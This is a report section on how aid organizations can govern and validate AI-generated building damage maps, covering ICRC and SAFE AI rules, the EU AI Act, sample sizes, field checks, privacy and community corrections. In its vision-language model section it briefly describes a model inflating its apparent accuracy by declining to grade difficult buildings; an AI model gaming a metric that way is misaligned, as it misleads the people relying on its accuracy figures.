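An agency cannot tell from past results how well a damage model will work in the next disaster, so it has to decide beforehand how good a map must be and check each new one against that standard. Few organizations have rules for this. According to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026), 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly use AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of organizations have a formal AI policy.

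Most existing rules cover AI in general, so they apply to both VLMs and dedicated damage models. They help an organization decide who must approve a system and what to record, but the organization mostly has to decide for itself how many buildings to check and how many errors to accept.

### What existing rules require

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works mainly in armed conflicts, adopted an AI policy in 2024. In the Persian edition, *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه* (2025), the ICRC commits to using AI only where it is necessary and sufficient to reach a clear goal set in advance. Staff must rate each proposed system as low, medium or high risk and test it fully before introducing it. People must oversee the system and verify its outputs for as long as it is in use. If the ICRC cannot reduce the risks enough, it rejects the system or stops using it.

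The ICRC calls this guidance aspirational and leaves detailed rules for particular tools to its departments. In *Trying to square the circle*, ICRC policy adviser Devidal (2024) offers a test that is easier to apply: an organization that can't explain when, why and how it uses an AI system should probably not use it. For a damage map, a field officer should be able to tell a village leader which image the map came from, when a satellite took it and what "damaged" means.

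The UN guidance most relevant to damage maps concerns data rather than models. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), where UN agencies and other aid organizations agree on common policy, issued the second edition of its data responsibility guidance in 2023. It covers non-personal as well as personal data, so it applies even to a map without names. OCHA and its partners had used the guidance in at least 20 responses by then, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised IASC Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action*. OCHA later revised its own guidelines, which set a minimum standard for all its offices.

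IWG-SEM, the working group on satellite emergency mapping, provides the common damage scale described at the start. An organization needs these definitions before it checks a map, because two people will disagree if only one counts missing roof tiles as damage.

Developers also state limits on how their tools should be used. Robinson and colleagues describe HASTE's maps as aids for setting priorities, not as a replacement for field validation. An agency that refused a family help because of such a map would be using it against its developers' advice.

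### SAFE AI

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed governance framework for aid organizations, sorts uses of AI into three risk tiers. The examples in the table illustrate how these tiers could apply to damage assessment.

| Tier | Kind of use | Example | Typical time to complete the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advisory, easy to reverse, mainly internal | A VLM drafts captions for an image archive | 1–2 days |
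| 2 | Influences priorities or operations, with human oversight | A damage map helps decide which villages to visit first | 1–2 weeks |
| 3 | Directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information | A damage map alone decides who gets a repair grant | Varies |

When the tier is in doubt, the higher one applies. Most operational damage maps would belong in tier 2. The tier 2 process takes longer than the first days of a rescue, so an agency has to complete most of it before the disaster.

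For tiers 2 and 3, McElhinney and colleagues want organizations to include affected communities in testing. Before launch, the organization must also record the performance it considers acceptable, so that it can later show if the model has become worse, and name a person who can pause or withdraw the system. It needs a written incident plan, including what would trigger a pause and how it would notify the people affected.

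McElhinney and colleagues say there is no consistent way to verify how AI systems behave once organizations deploy them in fragile places, and that good results under controlled conditions do not reliably carry over. They do not prescribe a testing method.

Organizations currently apply the SAFE AI framework to themselves. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page, which lists version 1.2 from August 2026 as current, describes independent assurance as the next step. Until that exists, a completed SAFE AI file shows that an organization followed a process, but no outside body has confirmed that its damage map is accurate.

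### Whether the EU AI Act covers damage maps

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include AI intended to dispatch emergency services or prioritize their dispatch, and AI for emergency patient triage.

Damage maps are not on the list, so a map's status depends on its intended purpose. A system designed to rank collapsed buildings for rescue crews would probably count as high-risk, while a map for estimating debris or planning reconstruction probably would not. The Act also has an exception for systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, and a supplier might argue that it covers damage maps.

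The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so an organization needs to check which date is in force.

The Act's exemption for international organizations covers only cooperation with the EU or its member states on law enforcement and justice, which would not normally include disaster relief. UN agencies and the ICRC have legal immunities under other agreements, which may prevent regulators from enforcing the Act against them. An ordinary charity based in the EU does not have these immunities.

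### A validation procedure

The table outlines a procedure for checking damage maps. Some steps are established practice, at least in research or in individual disaster responses, and the rest are inferred from the errors described in earlier sections. Almost all the practical evidence comes from dedicated damage models, but an organization could test a VLM's damage grades in the same way.

| Step | When | Established practice | Inferred from the evidence |
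|---|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out events | Before the disaster | Researchers hold out whole disasters, and SAFE AI calls for testing before use | Choose disasters from similar places and look at the worst result |
| Local sample | First hours | HASTE users label a sample by eye, and DISHA generates sampling sets | Set the sample size in advance and report weak districts separately |
| Field checks | First days | Red Cross teams checked maps in Rolling Fork and the Philippines | Always visit some buildings that look intact from above |
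| Decision rule | Written beforehand, applied to the sample | SAFE AI recommends performance thresholds | Use the lower end of the confidence interval |
| Review | Weeks or months later | SAFE AI calls for monitoring and incident records | Match the map to inspection records, building by building |

For the held-out test, the supplier should list the disasters and countries in the training data, since the public datasets leave out much of the world. The organization can then choose past disasters that are not on the list but have the same type of hazard, similar houses and similar images to those where it plans to use the model. It also needs inspection records for them. If recall was 90%, 85% and 40% in three such disasters, reporting only the average of 72% would hide the 40%, which is the most important result.

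Nobody should adjust the model or its cut-off after seeing the answers. HASTE trains a new model for each scene, so a fair test has to cover the whole workflow, including the analyst. The organization could give two analysts an old scene and two hours each, then compare both maps with the inspection records. If a VLM's training data is undisclosed, a disaster after the model's release is a safer test, because its training data may include news reports about earlier ones.

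A model that passes is worth trying in the next disaster, but the new map still needs to be checked against a local sample. This can be quick. In Rolling Fork, the American Red Cross suggested the test on 25 March 2023, a satellite took a clear image that day, and Robinson and colleagues delivered results for 1,347 buildings on 26 March. They validated the model against a random selection of building footprints labelled by eye.

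Whoever labels the sample should do so before seeing the model's output, using the sharpest images available, preferably from a drone. The sample must not include buildings the analyst labelled to train the model, because the model has already learned from those labels.

### How many buildings to check

Recall depends only on buildings that are truly damaged, so those determine the sample size. To measure recall to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the number needed is

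n = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 0.10²

where *p* is the true recall. Nobody knows *p* beforehand, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest answer, about 96. If an analyst picks buildings at random, the total number to check depends on how common damage is.

| Share of buildings damaged | Random buildings needed to include about 96 damaged ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 192 |
| 10% | 960 |
| 5% | 1,920 |
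| 1% | 9,600 |

Labelling 960 buildings by eye takes one analyst four hours at 15 seconds per building, or four analysts one hour. Visiting them would take 160 hours at ten minutes each.

Suppose the sample contains 96 damaged buildings and the model found 80 of them. Its estimated recall is 83%. The Wilson formula, which works better than the simplest method when a percentage is high or the sample is small, gives the 95% interval:

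interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured recall of 0.833, *n* is 96 and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 75% to 89%. An organization that requires at least 70% recall can accept this map, but one that requires 80% cannot yet be confident the map is good enough, even though the estimate is above 80%.

A small disaster needs a smaller sample, because each building checked makes up more of the total. HASTE's reports apply a finite-population correction for this when they estimate the number of damaged buildings. If a town has 200 damaged buildings, checking about 65 of them is enough, instead of 96.

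Checking neighbouring buildings together has the opposite effect. Field teams like to check a whole street at each stop, but a model that misreads one house may misread the next for the same reason. The sample then has to grow by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of buildings per stop and *ρ* is how strongly the results at one stop resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten buildings per stop and a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 960 buildings become about 2,700. It may be better to check two or three buildings per street and drive further.

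A model can also fail in one district without the overall figure showing it. If the 96 damaged buildings are spread evenly over six districts, each has 16. A model that finds 13 of the 16 has a recall of 81%, but the interval runs from 57% to 93%. An organization that has reason to worry about a particular area, such as an informal settlement, should take a larger sample there and report the result separately.

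### Why buildings marked intact must be in the sample

Teams naturally visit the buildings that a map marks as damaged. They can then measure the map's precision, but not its recall, which is the share of all damaged buildings that it flagged. For example, a map might flag 2,000 of a town's 20,000 buildings, and a check of those 2,000 might find that 80%, or 1,600, are damaged. The table shows how much the recall could still vary.

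| Damaged share of the 18,000 unflagged buildings | Damaged buildings missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 90% |
| 2.2% | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 900 | 64% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 47% |

All four maps would look equally good to a team that visited only flagged buildings.

Most of the unflagged buildings are intact, so checking them at random is slow. Stratified sampling saves effort by dividing the buildings into groups and checking a larger share of the buildings in groups where mistakes are likely. Separating flagged from unflagged buildings hardly helps with recall, because the missed buildings are scattered among 18,000 others. Splitting the unflagged group by each building's model score, distance from known damage, or both helps more.

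Suppose the town has 400 missed buildings, and 300 of them are among 2,000 doubtful cases that scored just below the cut-off.

| Group | Buildings | Truly damaged | Number to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,600 | 50 |
| Unflagged, doubtful | 2,000 | 300 | 150 |
| Unflagged, apparently clear | 16,000 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,000 | 450 |

These 450 checks measure recall to within about 8 points, the same precision as 960 random checks in this town. The recall figure will be wrong unless the analyst weights the results by the size of each group. Each damaged building found among the 250 apparently clear ones represents 64 in the town, and each one found among the doubtful cases represents about 13.

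The method has a weakness when few errors turn up. An analyst would expect to find only one or two damaged buildings among the 250, and might find none. Even then, the true share in the group could still be about 1.2%, or 190 buildings. The saving also depends on the model's scores being informative. If missed buildings are as common in the clear group as in the doubtful one, the analyst might as well sample the unflagged buildings at random.

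### Field checks and the decision rule

The sample so far shows only whether the model agrees with a person looking at images. In Türkiye, field records showed damage to dialysis centres that Microsoft's map had missed. Field teams therefore need to visit some buildings that both the model and the analyst classify as intact.

The same town has 17,600 such buildings. Suppose a team visits 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds serious damage in five. That suggests about 880 more damaged buildings in the town, which would lower recall from 80% to 56%. With only 100 visits the estimate is rough, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 40% to 67%, but even this small check would show that the image-based figure of 80% was too high.

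The necessary check depends on how the organization will use the model. The organization should decide what it will do with the results before it sees them, because people under pressure can easily talk themselves into accepting a map they already have.

| Use of the map | What a bad map could cause | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to fly drones first | Some wasted flights | A quick look for obvious faults, and an "unchecked" label |
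| Choosing villages for the first relief teams | A badly hit village waits | A local sample with results by district |
| Ordering tents or trucks | Far too many or too few | A local sample used to correct the total |
| Deciding on a family's grant or whether a clinic is safe | Refused aid, or patients in an unsafe building | A visit to that building |

An r² score, which UN Global Pulse uses to judge DISHA's maps, could support some rankings of areas but not the last two uses.

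One possible rule is that relief teams use the map for ranking only if the lower end of the recall interval is at least 70% in every large district. If a district fails, teams could still use the map to add places to their list, but not to remove any. A village the map missed would then keep the priority it had from phone calls and local reports.

The cut-off for flagging a building also depends on the cost of mistakes. It makes sense to visit a building when

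probability of damage > cost of a visit ÷ cost of missing a damaged building

If missing a damaged clinic is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, staff should visit or phone every clinic with more than a 5% probability of damage. Staff first have to use the local sample to measure how often buildings with a given model score are damaged, because the score may not equal the probability of damage.

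The ICRC insists that people stay in control of decisions that affect lives, rights and dignity. An official who approves 20,000 damage grades with one click has little control over them. To have control, the official needs time to examine the map, other evidence to compare it with, and the authority to reject it.

### The review afterwards

When inspection records arrive, usually weeks after the decisions, the organization can match them to the map and calculate recall and precision for each district and type of house. It should keep the original map, because a corrected version would make the model seem more accurate than it was.

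The review should also cover what people did with the map, since even a perfect map made no difference if teams ignored it. If teams followed it and missed a village, staff need to know whether the model misread the images, the building footprints were missing, or someone assumed that an area hidden by cloud was undamaged.

McElhinney and colleagues advise organizations to secure a contractual right to audit the system during its use and after the contract ends. For a damage model, that right should cover access to the model version, the score for every building and the cut-off used to classify buildings as damaged. Without the scores, a reviewer could find the mistakes but not test whether a different cut-off would have avoided them.

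### Extra checks for vision-language models

VLMs need additional checks because their answers can change with the wording of a question or from one run to the next. The checks below are inferred from research, because no humanitarian organization is known to have published a validation of a VLM for damage assessment.

A supplier can replace a model without changing the product name, and test results for the old model may not apply to the new one. The organization should record the exact version, prompt and settings, and repeat its tests when any of them changes. McElhinney and colleagues also call for a new risk assessment whenever someone updates the model. The ICRC notes that software it already uses may later gain AI functions and need reassessment.

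**Repeated runs.** Google's agent gave different lists of schools and stores when researchers repeated the same query. A few runs on one image are not enough to rule out this inconsistency. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the less common of two answers, ten runs will all agree 35% of the time. At the same rate, running 300 images three times each would show disagreements on about 80 of them. A model can be consistently wrong, so this check does not replace the comparison with field truth.

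**Reworded prompts.** Staff could ask "Is this building damaged?" and "Is this building intact?" about the same images and check that the answers are opposites. Staff should also change the order of multiple-choice options. If these changes alter a large share of the damage grades, the organization shouldn't use the grades to compare neighbourhoods.

**The prompt should let the model answer "cannot tell".** A model that must choose between "damaged" and "intact" will grade a roof even when cloud hides it. The test should include images for which "cannot tell" is the correct answer. Because a model can improve its apparent accuracy by not grading difficult buildings, the organization should report recall both for the buildings it graded and for all buildings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buildings are damaged, and the model answers "cannot tell" for 200, including 50 of the damaged ones. If it finds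 45 of the other 50, its recall is 90% on the buildings it graded but only 45% overall. Someone has to examine the 200 buildings it did not grade.

**Image provenance.** Every image needs a record of its source, date, place and any processing. For a photograph, staff should look for the earliest copy and contact the photographer if they can. If software has sharpened an image, they should keep the original, since sharpening can add false detail. A VLM's answer about where a picture came from is not evidence of its origin, as Grok's errors showed.

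Agents need further limits because they can take several steps without anyone checking them. McElhinney and colleagues require a defined list of actions that an agent may take on its own, a complete log, a tested way to stop it and a named person responsible for each automated step. A damage-mapping agent might be allowed to fetch images and draft a list of clinics, but need approval before it sends the list to an ambulance service.

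### Privacy and security in conflicts

Satellite images rarely identify individuals, but drone and phone pictures can show faces, house numbers or injured people. The ICRC requires a data protection impact assessment before it acquires or uses an AI system. It also bars staff from entering confidential or personal data into unauthorized outside AI services. A worker could break that rule by uploading a photograph of a wounded man to a public chatbot to ask about the building behind him.

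Verifying an image's origin can conflict with privacy, because the GPS position used to check where someone took a photograph can also reveal where a family is hiding. An organization can restrict access to the original and share a copy without the location data.

Maps without personal data can be dangerous too. In a war, a map of damaged buildings also shows which ones are still standing and where people may be sheltering. An armed group could use it to see whether an attack succeeded. The Centre for Humanitarian Data warns that disclosing sensitive data can expose vulnerable communities to further harm or exploitation.

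Microsoft's lab releases HASTE's damage layers openly through the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public site for crisis data. After a hurricane, this lets small local groups use them without asking permission. In a conflict, it may be safer to publish totals for larger areas, delay the release or give the detailed map only to agencies that need it. But residents can't correct mistakes in the detailed map if they can't see it.

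The choice of supplier can also affect safety. *Mapping Humanitarian Tech* (Coppi, 2024) found that technology companies working with aid agencies almost always provided similar or related services to the military or law enforcement, sometimes at the same time and in the same place. If residents or armed groups think that an agency's mapping partner works for the other side, they may refuse to let the agency's staff in.

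The ICRC says it will not use AI suppliers that take a direct part in activities contributing to an armed conflict or have close links to the military activities of the parties to the conflict. It also looks for suitable open-source tools to avoid depending too heavily on one company. HASTE's code is open, so another organization could run it on its own computers, but it would still need satellite images, which often come from commercial companies.

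### Giving local people the power to correct a map

Residents know things that a satellite cannot show, such as which house has a cracked staircase or which shelters went up last month. McElhinney and colleagues hold that people have a right to know when AI influences decisions about them, to understand how, and to contest the result. They ask organizations to have a feedback channel ready on the first day of use. A July 2026 article in Alternatives Humanitaires argues that communities need to understand and influence such technology from the start.

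For a damage map, a working correction process could look like this:

1. A resident reports an error by phone, in person or through a local group, without needing to read the map.
2. Staff mark the building as disputed, or add it if it has no footprint.
3. Someone with authority to change the priority list reviews the report within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
4. The organization tells the resident what it decided and why.

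The third step matters most, because correcting the map doesn't help the resident if staff leave the delivery list unchanged. Devidal also calls for remedies that people can use, and for alternatives for those who can't or don't want to rely on AI. A family should be able to ask for an inspection regardless of how the model graded its house.

A district with good phone coverage may send hundreds of corrections, while one that lost its network sends none, so a lack of corrections doesn't mean the map is right. Because corrections arrive unevenly, staff should keep them out of the recall calculation, which needs buildings chosen at random. People may also falsely report damage to get aid, but an agency can limit this by inspecting a sample of the reports.

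### When checking takes time that people do not have

The main objection to these requirements is that validation takes hours, and people trapped under rubble may not have that long. An imperfect map on the first morning may save more lives than a carefully checked one the next day. This is a serious objection for search and rescue, especially where the alternative is no map.

If 40 teams work around the clock in shifts and each visits one building an hour, they lose an eighth of the first day by waiting three hours for a local sample.

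| | Visits in the first 24 hours | Share to damaged buildings | Damaged buildings reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor map, no check | 960 | 30% | 288 |
| Poor map, improved after the check | 840 | 60% | 504 |
| Good map, no check | 960 | 60% | 576 |
| Good map, checked anyway | 840 | 60% | 504 |

The check is worth the delay if it raises the share of useful visits by more than about 14%, for example from 50% to 57%. If the map was already good, waiting means reaching 72 fewer damaged buildings that day. The early hours also matter more for survival than the later ones, which this simple count doesn't reflect.

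The teams can start at once with places where the map agrees with emergency calls or local reports, while analysts check the sample and send corrections. UNDP works in similar stages. It says that RAPIDA, the system it used in Venezuela, provides early results within 72 hours, with expert review and field validation to complement the analysis.

The objection to delay is much weaker for other uses. Debris clearance and rebuilding take months, so a day of checking does much less harm than sending hundreds of trucks to the wrong place. A decision to refuse someone aid can usually wait until somebody has visited the house.

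Smaller organizations may object to the cost rather than the delay. An AI map can cost very little to produce, as WFP's did in Colombia, but labelling 960 buildings would take an analyst half a day, and field visits cost far more. Devidal warns that organizations can overestimate the savings from AI if they leave out staff training, safeguards and the difficulty of changing suppliers later.

Sharing results would reduce the work of testing a model. Several agencies often use the same model in the same disaster, so one local sample could serve them all if they agreed on what counts as damaged. They could also share the held-out tests and later reviews, including unfavourable ones. A small local charity could then build on those results and spend its own time checking the neighbourhoods it knows best.
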